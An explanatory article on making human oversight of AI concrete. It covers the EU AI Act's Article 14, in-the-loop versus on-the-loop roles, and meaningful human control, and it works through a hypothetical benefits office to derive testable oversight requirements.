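# Turning human oversight of AI into concrete technical procedures

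## What human oversight of AI is, and what the law asks of it

Human oversight of AI means that an organisation assigns people to monitor an AI system in use and to intervene when it risks causing harm. EU law requires it for a range of sensitive uses, and many people who work on AI safety regard it as the last safeguard when technical ones fail.

A hypothetical benefits office uses an AI system to screen claims and propose refusals, and an official must approve each refusal before it goes out. When a proposed refusal appears on her screen, she clicks to approve it. Nobody has told her how long she may spend on a case, and nobody has decided whether she sees the claimant's file or only the system's verdict. She does not know whether she may disagree with the system, or what her manager will think if she does so every day. The office can truthfully report that a human approves every refusal,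 but a claimant can learn very little from this about her chances of avoiding a wrong one.

### A working definition

People use "human oversight" to describe very different arrangements, so a single definition is useful. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of a 2025 Dagstuhl research seminar, provides a good one. It defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or legal provisions call for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that harms become less likely and less severe.

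In that definition, "deliberate" means that somebody has to name the overseers, train them and give them a place in the organisation. An overseer is a person assigned to monitor an AI system and intervene in it, so a clerk who happens to notice an odd letter is useful but is not an overseer. To monitor is to compare what the system does with a benchmark, such as a performance threshold, a legal standard or a professional norm. A person who watches outputs with nothing to compare them with is hardly monitoring. Intervention can mean correcting one output, halting a process, passing a case upwards or even retraining the system. To intervene, the overseer must understand when action is needed and have the means to act. An official who spots a wrong refusal cannot correct it if her screen offers only an "approve" button.

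Gaube and colleagues also separate three grades of effectiveness, each harder to reach than the one before. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, she has to recognise inadequate outputs and decide whether to override them. In what they call synergy, she rejects wrong outputs and accepts right ones reliably enough that she and the system together do better than either would alone. This last grade matters because an official who overturns sound decisions along with unsound ones adds errors of her own.

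Their framework has two layers. The task layer consists of the work, the AI system and its users. The oversight layer surrounds it and has its own people, tools and rules. In their hospital example, an AI tool marks suspected bleeding on head scans, and a radiologist reads the scans with its help. A senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a gradual decline in the tool's performance. Some of this oversight happens case by case and in real time. Some is systemic, where people review aggregate results over days or weeks and change the system or how staff use it. Some checks compliance with laws and contracts. The layers describe roles, and one person can hold several. For example, a front-line radiologist who corrects a faulty report is both doing her own job and overseeing the tool.

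The definition gives the purpose that controls must serve, but nothing described so far is itself a control. A control is a specific technical or organisational measure, such as an alert or a spending limit, that somebody can build, assign and test.

### In the loop and on the loop

Engineers and lawyers often describe a human involved with an AI system as "in the loop" or "on the loop". Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, complain that people use "in the loop" both for an annotator who labels training examples when a learning system queries her and for a manager who could, in theory, override a hiring recommendation. They propose sorting cases by what the human causes to happen.

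A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without her contribution, so she acts as a gate. A human is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default and she can prevent, change or override them; Baum and Laux call her a switch. An easy test is to ask what happens when she goes home. In the benefits office, the refusals pile up unsent, so the official is in the loop. Suppose instead that each refusal goes out after an hour unless she blocks it. Her screen might look almost the same, but she is now on the loop, and if she is away for a day, that day's refusals go out unexamined. Baum and Laux think the two arrangements differ in kind, and the benefits example seems to support them. They think an older scale of automation levels hides this difference by placing the arrangements at adjacent levels, five and six.

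A mandatory sign-off counts as in the loop however routine it has become, because the decision cannot proceed without it. The label applies to a decision process, so it may differ within one machine. Baum and Laux imagine a self-driving car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes (in the loop) and picks its own route unless the driver overrides it (on the loop). In an emergency, it brakes too fast for anyone to intervene, though a person might still adjust the braking thresholds beforehand. They call setting limits in advance anticipatory on-the-loop control, and distinguish it from live monitoring and the periodic review of logs.

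Baum and Laux treat oversight as an on-the-loop role with extra conditions. The overseer must be systematically prepared and in a position to monitor consciously and intervene to reduce the risks substantially. An official who approves everything without judgement is therefore in the loop but not overseeing. Baum and Laux accept that one person can hold both the in-the-loop and oversight roles, and that sometimes nobody else is available. But they regard this as a design problem, because she is then part of the process she is supposed to criticise. They suggest placing a structurally independent overseer at a higher level, or building the system so that it shows where her judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

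The distinction roughly matches two pieces of EU law. The older is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, an organisation may still automate such decisions with the person's express consent, where a contract makes it necessary, or where EU or national law authorises it. The safeguards it must then provide may include a right to human intervention.

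Article 22 resembles the in-the-loop arrangement because whether it applies depends on whether a human took part in the decision. Baum and Laux point out that a perfunctory human approval step could satisfy that wording. The UK's version of the rule, under the heading *Automated individual decision-making*, is stricter because it counts a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. People can also dispute which step is the decision. Baum and Laux cite the SCHUFA case, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision, even though a score looks like only an input to someone else's choice.

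Article 14 of the EU AI Act resembles the on-the-loop arrangement, since it concerns people who watch a running system and can correct or stop it. Baum and Laux conclude that this kind of oversight, done well, may protect people better than the human approval before each decision that Article 22 of the GDPR seems to demand. Their conclusion is plausible, but Article 14 fits the on-the-loop arrangement only loosely. It doesn't use the terms "in the loop" or "on the loop". It also covers systems that only make recommendations to a human who then decides, and its last paragraph requires people to confirm certain results before anyone acts on them.

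### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The EU AI Act divides its duties between providers and deployers. A provider is an organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service. A deployer uses the system in its own work. If a software company sold the benefits office its screening system, the company is the provider and the office is the deployer. Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, the categories with the Act's strictest product duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Systems for public authorities that are in use before those dates have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

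Paragraph 1 of Article 14, in the text that the Council of the European Union published, requires providers to design and build high-risk systems, including their human-machine interfaces, so that people can oversee them "effectively" while they are in use. Providers therefore cannot ship a system that nobody could supervise and leave their customers to fix it.

Under paragraph 2, the aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in intended use and in misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. The emphasis is on risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. Oversight is therefore no substitute for meeting those requirements.

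Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be "commensurate" with the risks, the system's level of autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, such as a function that blocks payments above a limit. It can also identify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a second review of certain refusals, either instead of built-in measures or alongside them. Under Article 13, the provider must describe the oversight measures to the deployer in the instructions for use.

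Paragraph 4 is the longest and the nearest to a specification. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the overseers can do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- They can properly understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and duly monitor its operation, which includes detecting and addressing anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance.
- They can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The Act mentions systems that give recommendations to human decision-makers in particular, and experimenters have found that algorithmic advice can indeed make some people's decisions worse. The wording asks for awareness of the tendency, which is less than freedom from it.
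- They can interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools and methods are available. If the benefits system prints a score of 0.83 beside a claim (an invented figure), the official needs to know what it is a score of.
- They can decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. This settles one of the official's questions, at least on paper: she must be able to disagree.
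- They can intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it, through a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. A safe state is a condition in which the stopped system does no further harm and leaves no dangerous half-finished action, such as a claim that one database shows as closed while another still expects documents from the claimant.

The fourth ability concerns single outputs and the fifth concerns the whole system, so a working "reject" button does not provide the fifth. The provider has to make all five abilities possible, but whether anyone at the benefits office uses them depends on the office.

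Recitals are the explanatory passages before the articles. According to recital 73 in the Council of the European Union text, oversight measures should guarantee, where appropriate, that the system has built-in operational constraints it cannot override. The recital also calls for mechanisms that guide and inform the overseer in deciding "if, when and how to intervene".

Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a reference database. The deployer may not act or make a decision based on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, and the only rule in Article 14 that sets a number of people. Under Recital 73, the two may come from different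 organisations, and one may be the system's operator. It can be enough for the system's logs to record the separate verifications automatically, and Article 12 requires those logs to identify the people who took part. A large exception covers law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where the rule does not apply if EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

### What the deployer has to do

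Article 26 sets out the duties of deployers, the organisations that use the system. They must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must use the system according to its instructions and monitor its operation on that basis. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national regulator) without undue delay, and suspend use. They must report any serious incident immediately, first to the provider. They must keep the system's automatic logs, as far as they control them, for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Where the system makes or helps to make decisions about people, as in the benefits office, they must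 inform those people that they are subject to it.

Within these limits, the deployer remains free to organise its own resources when carrying out the measures the provider has indicated, so the benefits office can largely decide its own staffing. Under Article 27, a public body must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before it first uses most kinds of high-risk system. The assessment must describe how the body will implement human oversight, so the benefits office would at least have to describe its official's role in writing. The body must also notify the market surveillance authority of the results.

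It is harder to tell from the law's text what an oversight procedure should say. The provider has to make it possible to oversee the system "effectively", through measures "commensurate" with the risk, and to equip the overseers as "appropriate". The deployer has to find people with the "necessary" competence and give them the "necessary" support. Paragraph 4 firmly supports the official's right to disagree, but how much time she gets for each case and which documents she can see while deciding depend on how the provider and the office interpret these terms.

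## Why the principle does not say what to build

An engineer designing the benefits official's screen from Article 14 would soon have to guess. Better drafting might remove some of the guesswork, but most of it has deeper causes, at least five of them distinct.

### People want oversight for different purposes

In a talk at the 2025 Dagstuhl seminar, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg listed reducing risk, preserving human autonomy and securing accountability among the aims of oversight (recorded in the seminar report, *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues). The benefits office would build something different for each of these aims.

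If the aim is fewer wrong decisions, the office should send the official the cases where she is most likely to improve the result. If a trial showed that she overturned more sound refusals than unsound ones, the office should retrain her or take her out of the process.

If the aim is respect for the claimant, that trial hardly matters. A woman about to lose her income is arguably owed the attention of a person who can understand her circumstances, even if it never changes the outcome. *Human oversight of AI systems*, an analysis by the lawyer Krzysztof Wojdyło published by In Principle, traces the AI Act's oversight requirement to respect for human autonomy. In his view, people must oversee these systems so that human awareness of dignity, rights and social context influences what the systems do. He accepts that this will slow some systems down and perhaps stop others. An office with this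 aim would have someone read every file, and might let claimants speak to that person.

If the aim is to have someone to hold responsible, the office needs a named official with real authority and a record of what she saw and why she agreed, because her signature alone would only give the office someone to blame.

The stated aim of Article 14 is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. But dignity is itself a fundamental right in EU law, so this doesn't fully settle the dispute. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, also adopt risk reduction as the aim and see no inherent conflict with the others. Even if there is none in principle, the aims still compete for the official's time. If she spends an hour reading sound refusals out of respect for the claimants, she has an hour less for the doubtful ones.

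### Some harms have no agreed measure

The benefit rules usually settle whether a refusal was wrong, at least after an appeal. Unfairness is harder to establish, because fairness has several definitions and no system can satisfy all of them at once, as Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) point out in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*

A calculation with invented figures shows why. Two groups of claimants, A and B, each submit 1,000 claims, and more of group A's are invalid. In both groups, the system recommends refusing 90% of the invalid claims and 10% of the valid ones.

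| Invented figures | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid claims | 400 | 100 |
| Valid claims | 600 | 900 |
| Invalid claims the system proposes to refuse | 360 | 90 |
| Valid claims the system proposes to refuse | 60 | 90 |
| Share of proposed refusals that are wrong | 14% | 50% |

A person with a valid claim runs the same 10% risk of being wrongly flagged for refusal in either group, which looks fair. It looks unfair, however, that half of the proposed refusals in group B are wrong, compared with one in seven in group A. The office could retune the system to equalize the shares of wrong refusals, but then either the 90% catch rate for invalid claims or the 10% risk for valid ones would differ between the groups. No tuning can make all three figures equal across the groups as long as the groups contain different proportions of invalid claims and the system catches some of these while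 wrongly refusing some valid ones.

So an instruction to "watch for unfairness" is incomplete until somebody chooses a definition, and that choice can't be settled by collecting more data. Even then, the official can't see this kind of unfairness in any single case. Detecting it requires counting across hundreds of cases, which calls for a different control from an approval screen. Langer, Lazar and Baum ask whether a monitoring tool really works if it detects only one type of unfairness, and it does under the definition it was built for.

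### Some requirements are states of mind

Overseers must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias and "properly understand" the system's limits. Suppose an official takes a course on automation bias and can still define it a month later, but approves each of the system's refusals in four seconds. It is hard to say whether she has remained aware of the bias.

Her behaviour wouldn't be unusual. Sterz and colleagues explain that automation bias is especially likely when a system works well, because people can then rationally turn their attention to other tasks. If nothing bad happens for a while, they can develop what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness". A good system may therefore reduce the awareness that the law is meant to preserve in the overseer.

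The office can record that she attended the course, how she scored in a quiz and how long she spends on each case, but none of these is awareness. Finding out what she does when the system is wrong would be more useful, but it would replace the Act's requirement with a different one. Sterz and colleagues also find it odd that the Act singles out automation bias, when hindsight bias, exhaustion and poor motivation matter too. An office could follow the wording closely even if the official responsible for refusals is too tired to read them.

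### The right control depends on the setting

A factory robot that works beside people may need a stop button. Sterz and colleagues suggest that for a tool that ranks university applications, it might be enough that the overseer can disregard a ranking and report problems to the provider. A stop button would do little to protect applicants, since they are not in immediate danger.

The working groups at the Dagstuhl seminar met the same difficulty. One group considered a person overseeing a fleet of self-driving cars remotely. She does not watch continuously but steps in when a car alerts her to a critical situation, so she needs to know quickly where the car is and why it sent the alert. The most urgent decisions are left to the cars. The group asked whether a safe state exists for such a car. Another group, which considered software that matches applicants to jobs, asked what a "safe state"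 means for a system that does not act in real time. The overseers also need different skills. Langer, Lazar and Baum think that driving may demand vigilance over long periods, while hiring and credit scoring may call for training in ethical reasoning.

How much oversight a system needs also depends on whether people can reverse its output. Wojdyło imagines a system that monitors several thousand students during an exam and removes those it flags for cheating. A removed student loses her chance to sit the exam, so he concludes that a person must review each removal before it takes effect. When people can reverse an output, he thinks it may be enough to review selected cases afterwards, such as contested ones.

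Whether a benefit refusal is a reversible output depends on the claimant. The office can pay arrears to a claimant who wins her appeal, but if she has no savings, she may have lost her home by then. The software company probably doesn't know whether the office's claimants have savings.

### The provider and the deployer each hold part of the answer

The software company decides whether the screen shows the claimant's file, and the office decides how many cases the official must clear in a day. Suppose the company designed the screen for ten minutes of review per case, but the office allows the official only one minute, and wrong refusals go out. Each can blame the other, because the company built a system that a person could oversee and the office assigned a trained person to oversee it.

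Wojdyło notes in *In Principle* that the Act requires providers to make oversight possible, but no provision explicitly requires deployers to exercise it. Read literally, the deployer's duty to assign oversight to competent people specifies who should oversee the system, but not whether anyone has to. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, but the provider might have forgotten to include any oversight measures in them.

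Wojdyło rejects the literal reading because the recitals describe oversight as necessary for safety, and requiring public bodies to describe how they will implement it makes little sense if it is optional. His reading is more convincing. Still, a manager would find it easier to get money for three more officials if the text stated the duty of oversight and lawyers did not have to infer it.

### Meaningful human control

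One attempt to make the principle precise grew out of the debate over weapons. Campaigners and diplomats adopted the phrase "meaningful human control" for the idea that people should stay in control of decisions to use lethal force, and so stay responsible for them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, observed that designers had no detailed theory of what the phrase meant, and set out to supply one. They thought that merely having a person in the loop was not enough for meaningful control.

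Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory has two necessary conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) calls these two parts world-tracking and reason-tracking. Whether a system meets the condition depends on how it would have behaved in different circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies. It did well only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf, so it was not tracking the animals.

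The benefits system could fail in the same way. Perhaps it has learned to refuse claims with blurred scans, because incomplete files often arrive as blurred scans. Its record might look good, but a claimant could change its verdict by using a better scanner. It could also fail to track reasons. If the office decides to excuse late documents from people in hospital and the system keeps proposing to refuse their claims, the office's reasons are making no difference. The office could check for both failures by changing one feature at a time in copies of old claims and seeing which changes alter the verdict.

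Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to understand that others may rightly hold her to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which nobody meets both requirements. The programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will make the moral decisions, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

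The benefits office could easily end up in the same position. The engineers may know that the system handles irregular earnings badly and assume that officials check for this. The official knows she will answer for the refusals, but nobody has told her about the problem with irregular earnings. The arrangement then fails the tracing condition even though a human approves every refusal. This is a gain in precision because it points to something the company can do, which is to tell her about the problem.

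The theory leaves several questions open, as its authors acknowledge. It does not specify whose reasons the system should track. The legislature wants every entitled person to receive her money, the manager wants the backlog cleared by Friday, and the official wants to treat each claimant decently. A system that faithfully tracked the manager's reasons might qualify. The theory also does not specify how responsive the system must be, because that varies with the setting. Meaningful human control is also compatible with bad ends. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the law of war is still in control of it, and culpable. By the same logic, an office that wanted to refuse valid claims could be in full control of a system that did so, and claimants would know whom to blame but be no more likely to receive their money.

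Later work has narrowed the first of these gaps a little. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) draws on Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's distinction between proximal reasons, which are close to a single action, and distal ones, such as plans and values. A self-driving car may respond perfectly to every reason to brake or merge and still fail to track the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. The benefits system might likewise respond to each missing form and still fail to serve its purpose of paying people who are entitled. The distinction gives a designer another thing to check, but it doesn't help her choose between the legislature's plan and the manager's.

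Other researchers have begun to measure this kind of control. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines behavioural data with questionnaires about how much control drivers of partly automated cars feel they have. Using both is sensible because a feeling of control is weak evidence by itself. For example, the commanders who overestimated their weapon would presumably have reported feeling a lot of control.

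### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz and colleagues, who work in psychology, law, philosophy and computer science, start from the overseer instead of the system. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power means that the official can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. This excludes what they call pseudo-options, such as a broken stop button. If her "reject" button only returned the claim to the system, which then proposed the same refusal again, she would have no causal power.

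Epistemic access means that the overseer knows enough about the situation, including what the risk is and what would avert it. She doesn't need perfect knowledge, but an official who sees only the verdict probably has too little. Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14(4) mentions interpreting the system's output but never its input, although understanding the input can matter just as much. For the official, the input is the claimant's file, and nobody has decided whether she may see it.

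Self-control means an overseer can decide on a course of action and follow it through. She may lack it if she is badly short of sleep, or if her job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. The official may have it at the start of the day and lose it by her two-hundredth refusal.

She has fitting intentions if she wants to reduce the risks while giving other interests their due weight. Sterz and colleagues describe a person who must both prevent unfair hiring and invite only the best candidates to interview. If she can correct an unfair result only by inviting people who look less suitable, her two duties conflict. The benefits official has a similar problem if her manager praises her for clearing cases quickly. She may also stop overriding refusals if she has to write a report each time. The AI Act has little that directly matches this condition, since it regulates what people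 do rather than what they want, so it offers the official little help with her worry about what her manager will think.

The conditions are useful for diagnosis, and a designer could work through the sixteen factors that Sterz and colleagues list as usually helping or hindering them. Training can help with all four conditions. Time pressure reduces epistemic access and, if the chance to override lasts only a split second, causal power as well. Sterz and colleagues also hold that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so an office that gives the official no power and no information can't make her morally responsible by having her sign.

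The conditions require causal power and epistemic access to be "sufficient" and intentions to be "fitting", but they set no amounts. The office needs to know whether eight minutes and a two-page summary of the file would be sufficient. Sterz and colleagues describe how much effectiveness is enough as an important open question, and leave it aside.

The "if and only if" is also questionable. It is plausible that an overseer who lacks one of the four conditions will usually fail, but less plausible that having all four guarantees success. An official with the whole file, a free hour and good intentions may still misread a medical certificate. One could reply that her knowledge was then insufficient, but in that case the office can only tell whether it was sufficient from the outcome. The conditions are more useful for finding faults in oversight than for proving that it will succeed.

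### The case for open wording, and the case against

Sterz and colleagues regard the vagueness of their definition as "an essential feature", since the same oversight may be effective in one setting and useless in another. US weapons policy has long taken this approach. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), a directive on autonomy in weapons, required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department rewrote the directive in January 2023 and kept that phrase.

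The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes the official defence of the phrase from a 2018 government white paper. According to the white paper, what is appropriate can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of one weapon. This is reasonable, because a crew defending a ship against an incoming missile may have seconds, while planners considering an attack on a building may have days. No fixed number of minutes would suit both. Open wording can also cover new technology. The department wrote the phrase in 2012, and it could apply to weapons that use AI techniques developed later.

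Besides using the phrase, the directive requires realistic tests and adequate training. Three senior officials must approve certain weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding, unless the Deputy Secretary of Defense waives the review for an urgent military need. So specific people are responsible for applying the open-ended phrase. The benefits office's nearest equivalent is an assessment of the effect on fundamental rights, which the office writes itself.

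Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version of the directive explains what an "appropriate level" is or who determines it. The senior review partly settles who decides, but it gives outsiders no standard for judging the decision. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, revised doctrine on choosing targets describes a future move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". "Appropriate levels of human judgment" could describe either kind of system. A defender would say the wording is durable, while a critic would say it rules nothing out. The phrase may not last, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons, according to the same Bloomberg reporting in Formosa Deportiva's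 *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*.

Langer, Lazar and Baum make the critic's argument about AI regulation in general. They write that without concrete standards, "virtually any implementation could be considered compliant". They worry most about audits that accept justifications made up afterwards, since in hindsight an organisation can present any arrangement as the best possible one. If a claimant complained, the benefits office could say that forty seconds a case (an invented figure) was appropriate for simple claims, and the claimant could not prove it wrong from the word "appropriate" alone. Langer, Lazar and Baum add that the uncertainty is hard on small firms with no compliance department.

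The case for open wording is strong for a statute but much weaker for a single system. A law that covers exam halls, hospitals and border posts can't sensibly fix the minutes per case. But the benefits office has one system, one kind of decision and a known number of staff, so it has no such reason to avoid setting a minimum review time for each refusal. Research alone can't settle the figure, because any threshold of "sufficient" oversight requires a normative judgement, as the legal working group at Dagstuhl concluded. Somebody with the authority to do so has to choose one. If the office chooses before the system goes live, and records who chose and why, it can't pick a figure to suit its defence after a claimant complains, though it may still choose badly and have to revise the figure.

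## Turning a risk into an oversight requirement

A manager setting a review time for the benefits office will probably start by dividing her staff's working hours by the number of refusals. The resulting minutes per case depend on how many staff she can afford. If she starts instead from the harm a wrong refusal could do, and then works out the review time and staff needed to limit it, the figure may exceed her budget. But she will know how much protection she is giving up and could explain that to a claimant.

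The AI Act favours the second approach, since Article 14 makes reducing risk the aim of oversight. *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), an article from the German electrical engineering association VDE, describes oversight as a risk control that the provider has to implement and verify within its risk management. AESIA (2025), Spain's agency for supervising AI, also ties oversight to risk management in its non-binding guide to Article 14. The provider of a high-risk system should therefore already have a list of harms, and somebody has to work out what a person could do about each one.

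Working from harms also keeps the job finite. Langer and colleagues point out that one can specify oversight in endless detail, down to the maximum time a person may spend on an oversight task, so nobody can write an exhaustive checklist. A designer who works from harms can stop when every harm on the list has a control. If the list turns out to be missing a harm, adding it later is manageable.

### The five parts of a requirement

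An oversight requirement has to state the harm, the sign that reveals it, the person who sees the sign, what she may do, and how soon her action must take effect. It helps to settle them in that order, because each depends on the ones before it.

The description of a harm should specify who gets hurt and how. "Wrong decisions" is too broad for the benefits office, because overpaying one claimant and refusing another need different checks. A better description is that a person entitled to benefit loses her income because the system proposed to refuse her claim and nobody noticed the mistake. Even this may need splitting if different causes would show up in different places. A reviewer can see a misread payslip in one file, but needs the totals to see that the system wrongly refuses one group of claimants more often than another.

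The sign must be something a person can observe in time to act. For the misread payslip, the sign is a contradiction between the payslip and the system's stated reason for refusing. An official can find it only if her screen shows both, so displaying both becomes a design requirement, even though Article 14 doesn't mention payslips.

Gaube and colleagues list three preconditions for monitoring: the information has to be available, the overseer has to notice it, and she has to interpret it correctly. Each can fail on its own. Suppose a payslip is available, but on page 31 of a scanned bundle. A hurried official will probably miss it. Another official might find it but mistake the monthly income for a weekly one. Showing the right page beside the system's reason would help the first official, while the second needs a clearer label or some training.

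The requirement should identify the responsible person by post and working hours. "The office will monitor refusals" doesn't specify who has the job or whether anyone will be on duty when the sign appears.

In Gaube and colleagues' framework, an overseer's options depend on two further preconditions. She must be capable of intervening, which requires permission, skill, willingness, an understanding of the situation and coordination with any other overseers. The intervention must also be feasible in her setting. Their air traffic control case shows that having the authority to intervene doesn't make every intervention feasible. Controllers may override the AI's recommendations and disable a malfunctioning function, but they can't pause air traffic while they decide what to do. Many organisations therefore keep a basic backup system with just enough functionality to land everyone safely.

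The deadline is the latest moment at which the action would still prevent the harm or keep it within an accepted limit. This is when the letter takes effect for a refusal, or when the money leaves the account for an irreversible payment.

Sometimes a designer can't fill in one of the five parts, for example because there is no sign until the harm is done, or no action that works fast enough. This means that a person can't control the harm, so the provider needs a technical control or should let the system do less. Similarly, AESIA's general rule is that, other things being equal, the less oversight a person can exercise, the more demanding the verification and governance have to be.

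### Who watches what

Deciding who should see a sign is harder when several people oversee the same system at different speeds. It helps to use Gaube and colleagues' distinction between a task layer and the oversight layer around it. In the benefits office, the task layer includes the officials who use the screening system and the targets they work to, so overseers have to watch the officials and their targets as well as the software. Gaube and colleagues treat people as optional in the task layer, since a system may run by itself, but as required in the oversight layer, where technology is optional.

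Overseers work in a loop. They monitor the task layer, assess the risk against the goals of oversight, decide what to do, intervene, and then monitor again to see what their intervention did. Real-time, systemic and compliance oversight all use this loop, though a real-time overseer looks at single outputs and a systemic one looks at totals. An overseer who can't reduce a risk herself can pass it to another level.

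An invented example, whose figures are also used in the staffing calculation, shows why an office would want more than one level of oversight. The office receives 1,200 claims a day. The system proposes to refuse 240 of them, and 12 of those refusals are wrong. An official who finds one of the 12 is doing real-time oversight. If the officials find them all, they overturn about 60 refusals in a five-day week, and chance would usually move that total by no more than about 15 either way. Suppose a software update then doubles the share of wrong refusals. Each official sees only a few more and may not consider that significant, but the weekly total rises to about 120. An analyst told to investigate any week above 85 would catch the change within a week and would rarely raise a false alarm.

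However, her rule counts only the refusals that officials overturn, which may be far fewer than the wrong refusals. If officials upheld every refusal, the count would fall to zero and the system would look perfect. The analyst therefore also needs a measure that doesn't depend on the officials, such as the number of claimants who win on appeal, though appeals may take months.

Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into a template with headings for each part of both layers and each step of the loop. A developer, deployer or auditor fills in the levels that concern them. Teams of the framework's own authors tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics.

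In the hiring case, an AI system rates applicants from recorded video interviews. One module transcribes what they say. Another, trained on 1,000 earlier applicants and their responses, scores each applicant's fit for the job from 0 to 100 per cent. Poor audio causes more transcription errors for applicants whose first language isn't English than for others, and these errors can lower their scores. A hiring manager oversees individual cases, using a tool that warns her about poor audio and transcripts with many wrong words. A technician watches for shifts in the ratings of different groups. Compliance officers judge whether the problems others report amount to unfairness.

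When the team wrote down roles and decision thresholds, they found a risk of diffusion of responsibility, in which each of two designated overseers might leave a problem to the other. They concluded that the roles needed clearer definitions. This could happen because, in the completed form, both the technician and the compliance officers are allowed to stop the scoring module, but nothing establishes which of them must. A procedure written only as "a human oversees the scores" would have hidden the problem.

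The completed form is still not a testable requirement. It describes the harm, the signs, the people and their powers quite well. But it has the overseers rely on their training, duties and discretion, and gives no error rate at which the hiring manager must ignore a score. It lists the large number of applicants and the limited time for checking them as a risk, but doesn't quantify either. It also sets no deadlines for the interventions. The evidence for the template is rather thin, since its authors tested it on cases they wrote themselves and didn't compare the results with those of people working without it. The template seems good at exposing gaps between roles, but its users have to supply numbers such as error rates and deadlines.

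AESIA's guide has a similar gap in an example that resembles the benefits office case. An imaginary system predicts which families face social exclusion, so that an authority can grant them aid. The guide recommends telling the people responsible, in plain language, whether the authority is following its own aid policies, how accurate the predictions have been, and whether similar families receive similar predictions. These are sensible things to monitor, but the example doesn't set a level of inaccuracy at which somebody must act. AESIA warns that its examples are for teaching and can't serve as specifications for a real system.

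### The structure of the draft European standard

European standards bodies are drafting a more detailed answer, prEN 18229-3, a standard on human oversight in a series on trustworthy AI. In February 2026, when oversight still belonged to part 1 of that series, VDE wrote that the plan was to make it a harmonised standard. Once the EU cites a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, those who follow it are presumed to comply with the law.

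DIN, the German standards institute, published its edition of the draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), in August. The full text costs €105.20 or more, but the table of contents is free and shows how the drafters divided up the problem.

The main clause opens with objectives and then turns to risk management, under six headings:

- identification of risk scenarios
- reaction timeframe
- selection and documentation of measures
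- technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention
- overload and conflict
- review of oversight assignments

The reaction timeframe sensibly comes before the selection of measures, because some measures are too slow for some risks. A weekly review, for example, can't prevent damage that all happens within two minutes. But a designer who follows the five parts in order chooses the overseer before setting the timeframe, so she will sometimes find that the overseer can't meet the deadline and have to go back.

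The draft then sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. Taken in their ordinary sense, these terms mean that people examine what the system has already done, step in when an alert is raised, or watch the system the whole time it runs.

Retrospective review comes too late for irreversible harms, though it suits harms that appear only in totals. Intervention after an alert works only if somebody foresaw the fault well enough to write an alert for it. Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive watching, which is a weakness of continuous monitoring even though it seems the safest option. The benefits analyst's weekly count is a retrospective review. Real-time oversight could use either alerts or continuous monitoring.

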